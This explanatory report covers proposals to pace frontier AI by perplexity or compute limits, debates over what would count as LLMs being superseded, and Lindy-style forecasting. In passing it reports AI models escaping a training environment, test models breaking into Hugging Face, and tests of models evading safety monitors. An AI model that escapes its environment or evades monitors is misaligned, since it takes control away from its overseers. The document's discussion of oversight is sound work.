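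Thirty days is enough to test for a known ability, but probably too short to strengthen many outside defences if the test finds it. A review before release also does nothing about accidents inside a company, such as the one in July, when OpenAI models that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face. A framework that covers only top models leaves out older abilities as they become cheap and widely available, which is the problem Toner's fixed-capability targets are meant to address.

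Outsiders can't easily judge whether the government's thresholds are sensible because, according to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework. President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord in September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

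### Proposals to limit pace

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

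Such limits would control the pace because each increase in capability would have to wait for the safeguards, so the frontier would stall if safety research did. They could also guard against abilities that nobody has thought to test for, since they apply to general capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made this point a week earlier. He expected "further transformative capabilities" soon, did not know what they would be and thought that developers might not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

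Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They argued that the rules have to be shared because a company that is cautious alone loses ground to its competitors. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

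Other proposals limit what goes into AI research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest on safety. Companies would have an incentive to relabel their work as safety research, so the definition counts doubtful cases as capabilities research. Dario Amodei has suggested that companies slow the loop of self-improvement by waiting a set number of days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research.

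None of these limits would remove an ability that attackers already have through downloadable models.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The calculation uses the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 for four tokens, their product would be 1/256, and its fourth root, the typical probability per token, would be 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by this number, so it would be 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

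Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the average training penalty, or loss. This log-perplexity is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Pachocki expects the new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published its own models' perplexity scores to start a shared standard. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. The philosopher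 Toby Ord fears that the acceleration may be an artefact of measurement; Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

Perplexity scores from different companies are not directly comparable because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/4. A model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 4 on it, while a model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a perplexity of 2, even though both predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026)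 think a neutral third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raised a more serious objection, that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning. His paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a log-perplexity of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower log-perplexity, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit between those two values would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

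Kaplan also worries about how companies would respond. They could train smaller base models and push reinforcement learning harder, which might make the models less safe. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

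Limiting computing power instead would also leave gaps. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, because algorithms had improved so much.

His figures are a strong argument against making perplexity the only limit, but a weaker one against using it at all, because the OpenAI models he compares come from a period when pretraining was improving slowly and most gains came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining progress has since sped up sharply, so a cap now would restrain a larger source of progress. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple cap for this kind of reason, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. They think present base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and they warn that unused algorithmic advances would accumulate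 while the cap was in place. They still think the extra time is worth having unless the later catch-up does more harm than the delay did good.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify them. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it would probably look worse than OpenAI under a simple limit per token. But the comparison among OpenAI's own models does not depend on how Anthropic splits text into tokens.

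### Reassessment triggers

Any of these rules can go out of date when the pace changes. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, recommend reassessment triggers, which are developments that should prompt policymakers to revisit their forecasts. They also advise continuous monitoring if timelines are short. In the example above, replacing six-monthly tests with continuous monitoring raises the safe trigger from 30 hours to 94 at the recent pace. Some margin is still needed because safeguards take three months to put in place.

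Continuous monitoring requires current data, which companies mostly keep to themselves. The bend in OpenAI's perplexity trend dates from about February 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until 22 November. A government whose rules were triggered by that event would have reacted up to nine months late, long enough for time horizons to grow more than fivefold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic has published a first set and plans to let independent evaluators track such figures from inside the company.

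## What would count as LLMs being superseded, and what experts expect

The replacement of LLMs would be an obvious trigger for reassessment, since trends measured on LLMs might no longer hold. But a government could use this trigger only after deciding what counts as a replacement, because two people who expect the same research results over the next five years can still disagree about whether LLMs will be superseded.

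### Four kinds of change

People use "new paradigm" to mean at least four kinds of change, and LLMs could remain central to AI after some of them.

| Change | Example | Would an LLM still be the core? |
|---|---|---|
| New network design, same training | A state-space model that learns to predict text | Yes, but it would not be a transformer |
| New training method, same design | A transformer that learns by reinforcement learning from the start | Not if text prediction disappears from training |
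| LLM as one part of a larger system | An LLM that passes requests to a separate planning program | Only if the LLM still does most of the work |
| Different principle of learning | Artificial neurons that signal in pulses, as brain cells do, and learn by a new rule | No |

New network designs are usually meant to reduce the memory and computation a model needs. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a transformer with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 320 gigabytes of memory to keep track of a million-token text, which is more than most hardware can hold. A state-space model reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its memory use stays the same however long the text gets. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length. Developers also build hybrids, which alternate attention layers with state-space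 layers or combine both inside one layer. Any of these designs could replace the transformer without replacing the LLM, because LLMs are defined by their training on text.

Genewein and colleagues count efficient designs such as Mamba and S4 as evolutions of the present paradigm, along with continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while in use. Many researchers already work on these problems with the largest models, and Genewein and colleagues think AGI will need some of the results. But they would count a new procedure for adjusting a network's parameters as a true paradigm shift. They expect such shifts mainly if the present paradigm reaches a ceiling.

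The distinction between evolutions and shifts is a matter of degree, because it depends on how new a change is. Genewein and colleagues list robust internal world models among the evolutions, but explicit representations of world models among the possible shifts. A laboratory that built a world model into an LLM agent might have made either kind of change. Training methods are also hard to classify. In their scheme, reinforcement learning after pretraining belongs to the present paradigm, but replacing ordinary pretraining with reinforcement learning could be a shift.

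A new network design can also change how a network computes, as well as its cost. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) argue in *The Transformer Paradigm* that the transformer was a new paradigm, although it stayed within deep learning. An ordinary network applies weights that were fixed during training. In a transformer, some parts calculate numbers from the current text that other parts then use as weights, so the network builds some of its operations as it reads. Earlier designs had done similar things, but the transformer made this central.

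Giunti and Garavaglia illustrate the idea with a Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to identify the person. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 72.8% of tests when its prompt described a personality and writing style, and in 35.5% when the prompt contained only an instruction to pass as human. Its trained parameters were the same both times. The result fits their account but doesn't confirm it, because any system that follows instructions should do better with more detailed ones.

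Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, draws a family tree of AI methods to avoid having to define a paradigm exactly. The main branches are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He asks which common ancestor AGI will share with today's LLMs. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun expects AGI to branch off after deep learning but before the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

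A forecaster can use the tree to say how large a change to expect, and Alexander uses the age of each branch to estimate how long that change might take. But the tree works badly for combinations, because a hybrid of attention and state-space layers has two parents, as does the system Marcus has in mind.

### Whether reasoning models and agents already count

Alexander's tree has a separate branch for step-by-step reasoning, whereas Genewein and colleagues treat reasoning models as part of the present paradigm. Reasoning models use the same network design as earlier LLMs with a new training method, and agents are larger systems built around an LLM. Since both still have an LLM at their core, neither has superseded LLMs in the sense that matters here.

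The training methods that taught LLMs to reason mattered a great deal for the pace of progress, even though they did not replace LLMs. The doubling time of the time horizon fell by about half around the time developers introduced them. Anyone watching only for a replacement of LLMs would have missed that change, so a reassessment trigger should also cover new training methods.

Agents may come to depend less on the LLM inside them. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) accepts that scaling a single model works, but argues that it brings diminishing gains and that systems of agents are a way past this bottleneck. One way to check whether a system still depends mainly on its LLM would be to swap the LLM for a much weaker one. If the system did nearly as well, its other parts would be doing the important work.

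### Turning the forecast into a question someone can settle

A forecast that LLMs will be superseded is testable only if it specifies a system, a measure, a date and a judge. Some of these are missing from *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?*, a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In early 2025, the question had the following probabilities.

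| Release of the next paradigm | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 10% | 10% |
| Second half of 2025 | 23% | 33% |
| First half of 2026 | 24% | 57% |
| Second half of 2026 | 18% | 75% |
| First half of 2027 | 14% | 89% |
| Second half of 2027 | 7% | 96% |
| 2028 or later | 5% | 101% (because of rounding) |

Only three people seem to have traded, so these numbers are weak evidence of what informed people believed. A bigger problem is that the question has dates and a judge, Manifold itself, but its wording gives no clear measure of what counts. The advance had to be significant and different in some way. Smarter models and larger context windows would not count, but a nearly infinite context window might, and so might a service that gave customers an autonomous agent. Agents can now work alone for hours, so one judge could rule that the next paradigm has already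 arrived, while another, using the definition from Genewein and colleagues, could rule that it has not.

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, set a more precise test in a public wager on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would be, and Rush bet against. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* follows the wager.

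Rush explained his side in *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (Potts, 2022). He had looked back over the transformer's first five years and concluded that its core design had stayed the same while data and training changed. He was also interested in S4, an early state-space model that was doing well on some tasks, and wanted to believe that a small lab could still invent something radically new.

By October 2022, however, Rush expected to lose the wager. Companies that train very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid major changes even if a better design exists. Chip makers then build hardware around transformers, which makes it harder to try anything else. Rush called the wager as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing. His reasoning also applies to other successors, because a better method can exist for years before it becomes dominant.

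With less than a month to go, Frankle looks very likely to win. Genewein and colleagues still describe large transformers as the basis of the current paradigm, and in October Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) called attention the mechanism behind the current AI revolution. Forecasters had also moved toward Frankle. His chance of winning rose from 56% to 64% on Manifold, and from 72% (13 forecasters) to 90% (16 forecasters) on a version of the question that will_aldred and elifland wrote on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024). One Manifold trader gave up betting on Rush after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

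Even this wager leaves room for dispute about the word "transformer-like". According to a trader who asked him, Rush counts a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, as long as the experts are transformers. Rush was less sure about diffusion models, which start from noise and refine the whole output step by step. Many of them consist mostly of transformer blocks, and he told Potts he would have to talk to Frankle about them. Traders have also asked about hybrids, which the proposition does not mention.

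Other Manifold questions define "transformer" in ways that could give opposite answers about the same model. Suppose the best model at the end of 2027 is a hybrid with one attention layer for every seven state-space layers. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which stood at 51%, requires attention to be the main way the model combines information from different tokens. The hybrid would probably fail that test, although the rule also accepts "linear attention", and some state-space layers are mathematically a form of it. The hybrid might pass under *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, at 63%, which requires a core with attention but allows many modifications and leaves the decision to one person. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves in favor of transformers if the result is too close to call.

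Choosing a judge may not settle the dispute either. Another Manifold question, on whether AGI will need any technology beyond transformers, relies partly on statements from leading researchers, who themselves disagree. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's.

The wager is about transformers, so its outcome would not settle whether LLMs have been superseded. Rush could have won because a state-space model trained to predict text overtook transformers, but that model would still have been an LLM. If Frankle wins, another kind of system could already be ahead in robotics, because the wager covers only language benchmarks.

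A better question might be whether the system with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2030 has a main network that first learned by predicting text. The two sides would choose a panel of judges in advance, and the bet would be void if the developer kept the training method secret. A separate question could cover attention. The index would probably still favour LLMs, since most of its tests date from a time when LLMs were the leading systems. A third question would therefore have to cover robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

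### What surveys and prediction markets show

Most surveys ask about AGI instead of a successor to LLMs. A partial exception is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's survey of 475 people, published in a March 2025 report (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475.

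The question was only about scaling current approaches, and it covered all of them, not just LLMs. The result therefore doesn't show that respondents believe LLMs will never reach AGI, though some people summarize it that way. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 from an LLM with lasting memory could have answered "very unlikely". Genewein and colleagues also report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for AGI, yet they think AGI may be possible within a decade.

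Another answer in the AAAI survey implies a larger change. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 62% thought that symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. They answered by early 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and their view of LLMs may have changed since.

The best-known source of dates is a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues report that the medians a year earlier were 2060 and 2164. The 2023 survey is now three years old and predates reasoning models.

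Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their RAND report and that people checked and revised it. Its details need some care. For example, the report describes the 2047 milestone in one place as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing most jobs at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its standing panel of experts in November 2025. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The panel also forecast whether AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. Within a year, AI solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Though only one result,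 it counts against the more cautious forecasters, and it came from the current kind of model.

Metaculus forecasters have changed their minds the most, moving their median date for AGI from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site has to define AGI by checkable conditions, and these are easier to meet than those in many other definitions, so part of the gap between Metaculus and the survey of AI authors comes from the difference in definitions.

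### Known biases

Studies of old predictions have found that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they make the prediction, although the data are limited. If that habit explained today's forecasts, the predicted date would move back by about a year each year. Instead, recent forecasts have moved earlier. The AI authors' median was 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023, and the Metaculus median went from 50 years away to about seven. The forecasters may still be wrong, but they are not simply repeating the old pattern.

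Surveys of researchers may also give dates that are too early, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The median date for full automation of labour is 69 years later than the median date for machines doing every task better than people, although the first would seem to follow soon after the second. Economic obstacles could explain some of that gap, but it is so large that the respondents may not have had a consistent picture of the future.

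Prediction markets react faster and have a good record on short, well-defined questions. They are worse at distant ones because traders must tie up their money until the question closes. Few people may bet on such a question, so a wealthy trader with a stake in AI could move the price. Skill at short-term forecasting may also not carry over to unprecedented events. In one tournament, experts and forecasters with excellent records still disagreed widely about the risks of AI after months of structured debate.

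Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This shared shift is evidence, but weaker than it looks, because the forecasters see the same model releases and read each other's work.

The AAAI result and the Metaculus date don't together imply that a successor to LLMs will arrive before 2033, because they come from different groups with different definitions of AGI in mind. The AAAI respondents who doubt that scaling current approaches will produce AGI may expect it much later, and the Metaculus forecasters, who put AGI around 2033, may expect LLMs to achieve it.

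### Three groups of experts

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups. One group, the scaling maximalists, expects AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s from larger versions of current systems, with AI helping with the research. They also expect better algorithms but think these matter much less than computing power. Dario Amodei is the report's main example of this group.

Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning is a sound foundation but that scaling it won't be enough. Some expect a few well-chosen innovations to lead to AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Others think AI needs a more radical change because of problems such as brittleness and a poor grasp of cause and effect, and that AGI may not come until the 2050s or later. LeCun belongs to this group, with dates towards the early end of its range, and Marcus is one of its most sceptical members.

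Economic sceptics mainly doubt that AGI would change the economy quickly. They expect the transformation in the 2040s or later because of regulation, slow-moving organisations and the need for robots and factories. Whether LLMs will be superseded is a separate question, so one person can be both a scaling maximalist and an economic sceptic.

The border between the other two groups is also less clear than their names suggest. A researcher who expects AGI in 2032 from an LLM with lasting memory could count as a maximalist by calling the memory an incremental improvement, or as a paradigm shift advocate by calling it a missing innovation. Their real disagreement is with people who think AI must return to a much earlier branch of Alexander's tree.

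Maximalists point out that the relation between computing power and performance has held over several orders of magnitude, and see no reason for it to fail at the next one. Their opponents reply that better predictions need not produce general intelligence, and that high-quality text is finite. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032. Maximalists answer that artificial data can replace it, which has worked so far in fields where a computer can check the results.

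Some sceptics go further and argue that LLMs can't invent their own replacement. If they are right, people will have to find the next paradigm, and automated research will not speed up the search much. Genewein and colleagues describe systems that already use LLMs to search for new algorithms and have found faster ways to multiply matrices and better chip circuits. These are better solutions to well-defined problems with a clear score. A new principle of learning would be harder to find this way, because its advantages might not show up in a small, quick test.

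Sarma and colleagues think that training runs costing $10 billion or more will provide the best evidence on scaling. Both sides expect such models to score higher on benchmarks but disagree about whether the models will also handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and complete long, multi-step projects. If performance on these tasks stayed poor despite far more computing power, the case for a new paradigm would be much stronger. But researchers would need tests that distinguish real generalisation from skilful recombination of the training data, and nobody yet knows how to build them reliably.

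## Methods for forecasting when a successor takes over

Forecasters can estimate when LLMs will be superseded without knowing what LLMs lack. The simplest method uses only how long the technology has lasted. Other methods extrapolate a challenger's market share or compare how quickly two designs improve as computing power grows, but these require a challenger that can already be measured.

### Lindy's rule

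In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and tried to guess how long it would stand. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account. Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he reasoned that it was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's life and had a 50% chance of coming in the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and it would have three times its current age left, or 24 years. At the end, three quarters would be over and it would have a third of its current age left, or two years and eight months. Gott therefore gave even odds that the Wall's remaining life would be between those two figures. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit.

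He published the general argument in Nature, as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that observers should not assume that their place, or here their moment, is special. Suppose something has lasted *A* years so far and will last *T* years in all. If the moment of observation is random, the fraction of its life already over, *A*/*T*, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It will last at least another *t* years only if *T* is at least *A* + *t*, which means that the fraction is at most *A*/(*A* + *t*). A number picked evenly between 0 and 1 has a probability *x* of being at most *x*, so

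chance of lasting at least another *t* years = *A*/(*A* + *t*).

The chance is one half when *t* equals *A*. This is Lindy's rule, that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it from an anecdote about comedians' careers and the regulars at Lindy's delicatessen.

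Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in Astral Codex Ten in 2026. The transformer was then nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally revolutionary paradigm and a 25% chance that it comes within three. Deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a median of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five for a change of that size. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI requires a change as big as deep learning should see a 25% chance of finding it within about five years. That is roughly how long people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will take.

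The table extends his calculation to two later starting points.

| Clock starts with | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | Median wait | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 43% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 16% |

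Some of the differences are reasonable, since replacing deep learning would be a bigger event than replacing today's reasoning methods. But the same paradigm can defensibly be dated from 2017, when it was invented, or from 2022, when it broke through with the public. Changing the start date from 2017 to 2022 raises the estimated chance of a successor within three years from 25% to 43%, without any new evidence about AI.

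Forecasters can also use the rule to estimate how long a trend will last. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dates the period of rapid scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and finds a 22% chance (2/9) that it ends within two years. He admits that the starting date is somewhat arbitrary. If the trend began in 2017, the chance is 18% (2/11).

These forecasts have very long tails. The formula gives a 25% chance that transformers last more than another 27 years and a 10% chance that they last more than another 81. The median remaining life equals the present age, but Ord shows that the average is infinite, because small chances of enormously long lives dominate it. The rule therefore does not forecast the average, though Alexander sometimes describes it that way.

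If the average remaining life is to equal the present age *A*, the forecast needs a different curve, on which the chance of lasting another *t* years is (*A*/(*A* + *t*))². For the transformer, this gives a 44% chance of a successor within three years and a median wait of 3.7 years. Two versions of the rule that sound almost the same thus give medians of nine years and less than four. Ord also describes a version in which a technology's health moves up and down at random until it hits a fatal minimum. The median remaining life is then three times the age, or 27 years for the transformer.

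### Laplace's rule and past breakthroughs

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem in the early 19th century. He imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white, putting each one back, and asked how likely the next ball was to be black after a run of white ones. If every mix is equally likely at the start, the chance of drawing a black ball after *S* black balls in *N* draws is (*S* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

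Take each year since 2017 as a trial and the arrival of a successor to the transformer as a success. Nine trials without a success give a chance of 1/11 for the next year. If that year also passes without one, the chance for the year after is 1/12, and then 1/13. The chance of three more years without a successor is

10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 = 10/13,

or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that one arrives within three years. This is close to the 25% from Lindy's rule, but it depends on the length of a trial. With trials of three years the answer is 20%, and with monthly trials it is 24.8%.

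*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows how a forecast can depend on the way time is divided into trials. In its example, two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. They disagree because they unknowingly started with different assumptions. Before any observations, the single-trial method gives a quiet decade a 1/2 chance, while the yearly method gives it 1/11.

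Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on trials by treating time as continuous. If nothing has happened in *A* years, their formula gives the chance that nothing happens in the next *t* years as (1 + *t*/*A*)^(−1), or *A*/(*A* + *t*). Laplace's approach and Gott's therefore give the same forecast.

The agreement also helps explain what the rule assumes. Suppose there is a fixed but unknown chance each year that a successor replaces LLMs. Every year without one is evidence that this chance is low, so the forecast date moves later. As Ord points out, the thing that has survived need not have become sturdier. The forecaster has only learned more about it, so the rule can apply to LLMs even if they are not becoming harder to replace.

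Laplace's approach has another advantage, which is that it can use several past events. If the observation period starts with the first of *S* events, Sevilla and Erdil recommend the formula (1 + *t*/*N*)^(−*S*) for the chance of no new event in the next *t* years, where *N* is now the number of years since that first event. Alexander's family tree of AI methods has four landmarks from 2010 onwards, starting with deep learning. With *S* = 4 and *N* = 16, the formula gives a 50% chance of another landmark within three years.

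That figure is the chance of any advance big enough to make the list, and such an advance might well leave LLMs in place. Counting only deep learning and the transformer lowers it to 29%. Counting from the start of the tree also lowers it, even though the event being forecast is the same. Six landmarks in about 70 years give a 22% chance of another within three years, less than half the figure from the four most recent ones.

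The formula assumes that landmarks arrive at a steady rate, but those on the list do not. The list has a gap of 43 years between 1967 and 2010, followed by gaps of seven, five and two years. The field may have sped up, but recent advances are also easier to remember, and people choose landmarks that turned out to matter for today's systems. The list leaves out the spread of backpropagation in the 1980s, for instance, although developers still use it to work out how to adjust a network's parameters. If a state-space model became dominant in 2030, a list drawn up that year would probably include early state-space models and might drop chatbots.

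### How far to trust a forecast from age

Gott's formula gives a 95% chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. He tested it on things that existed on 27 May 1993, the day his Nature paper appeared. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports that 40 of the 44 plays and musicals then open in New York had since closed, all within the predicted range. For 313 world leaders, the formula was right in 295 cases and wrong in 17, with one undecided.

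Those are good results for the 95% range, but the range is so wide that few outcomes would fall outside it. For the transformer, it runs from just under three months to 351 years. Success at the 95% level only weakly supports the forecasts that matter for AI policy, which concern the next few years.

More information can narrow the range a great deal, as Gott's own figures for Bill Clinton show. In May 1993 Clinton had been president for 127 days, and Gott's formula gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Including the election calendar, the two-term limit and the past rates of death, resignation and impeachment narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served 2,795 more. Gott accepts that such estimates can be more accurate than his formula, which he recommends mainly where no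 comparable records exist.

The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more basic objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He argues that Gott's reasoning from a random moment holds only before anyone looks at the age. In a large group of things picked at random, about half will be in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that each one has an even chance of doubling its age. A 60-year-old at a baseball game does not have a 50% chance of living to 120, even if half the crowd is in the first half of life.

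Caves says that a forecaster who knows something's age should start from prior beliefs about how long such things last, rule out lifespans shorter than that age, and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one. This gives Gott's formula only if the prior probability of a lifespan *T* is proportional to 1/*T*². That prior has no built-in time scale, such as a day or a decade. Caves accepts the formula as the best available guide when a forecaster cannot identify any relevant time scale.

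To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his physics department. For each of the six dogs over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, and to pay $2,000 if he lost. By Gott's formula, Gott could expect to make $3,000 by accepting all six bets. He declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Gott replied that the formula should work for a random dog, or for all 24 together, but not for a group picked because its members were the oldest. He expected his 95% ranges to hold for at least 22 of the 24. Caves thinks this reply concedes the argument, because Gott's best-known predictions are about single things of known age, such as the Berlin Wall or humanity. Alexander's forecasts for the transformer are also about a single thing of known age.

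Gott's formula is too optimistic about how long old dogs will survive, but it can also be too pessimistic. In 2008, baseball's Chicago Cubs had gone about a century without winning the World Series, so the formula gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without a win. If all 30 teams had the same chance each season, the probability of that would be only 3.5%. Players and managers change every few years, so a forecaster had good reason to expect a much shorter wait, and the Cubs won in 2016.

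AI also has identifiable time scales. Spending on computing power can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for decades, so if LLMs need that growth to keep improving, a plateau should come well before the far end of Gott's range. Data centres take years to build, and companies want to use their chips for several years, which makes it harder to replace LLMs quickly. These facts make a lifespan of three months or three centuries much less likely than the formula implies, though they aren't enough to predict a date.

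Ord's assessment lies between Gott's and Caves's. He considers the rule a good starting point for someone with little other information, but he calls its estimates well calibrated but often inaccurate. Suppose a technology lasts exactly 20 years, and once a year someone predicts that it will last as long again as it already has. The predictions in the first ten years will be too short and those in the last ten too long, so the errors balance. But the prediction made in year 2 is 16 years too short, and the one made in year 18 is 16 years too long.

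Gott's formula assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, which may not be true of people asking about LLMs. Gott would not use it at a wedding, because guests are there to see the beginning of the marriage. If hardly anyone would have asked about a successor before ChatGPT made LLMs famous, the question could only have come up after 2022, and counting LLMs as four years old fits his argument better than counting them as nine. But some researchers did ask earlier. Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush had already made their wager on the transformer when ChatGPT appeared.

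The seven-year scaling trend has another selection problem, because people write about trends that are long, steep and smooth. Researchers measure many things, and a few will show such trends partly by luck. Those trends are more likely than average to bend soon.

The number of AI researchers has also grown fast. Alexander calls this growth unprecedented for a scientific field and expects AI itself to speed up the search, so he treats the forecast from Lindy's rule as an upper bound. Ord's mathematics can account for some of this. If the yearly chance of a successor rises in proportion to the paradigm's age, at an unknown rate, the forecast follows the squared formula, which gives a 44% chance within three years. If the yearly chance rises exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears, and a longer past no longer means a longer expected future.

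A forecaster could then measure age in work done instead of years. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every three years. If the first three years after the transformer count as one unit of work, the next three add two units and the three after that add four, for a total of seven. The coming three years will add eight. Gott's formula, applied to units of work, gives a chance of 8/15, or 53%, that a successor arrives in that time.

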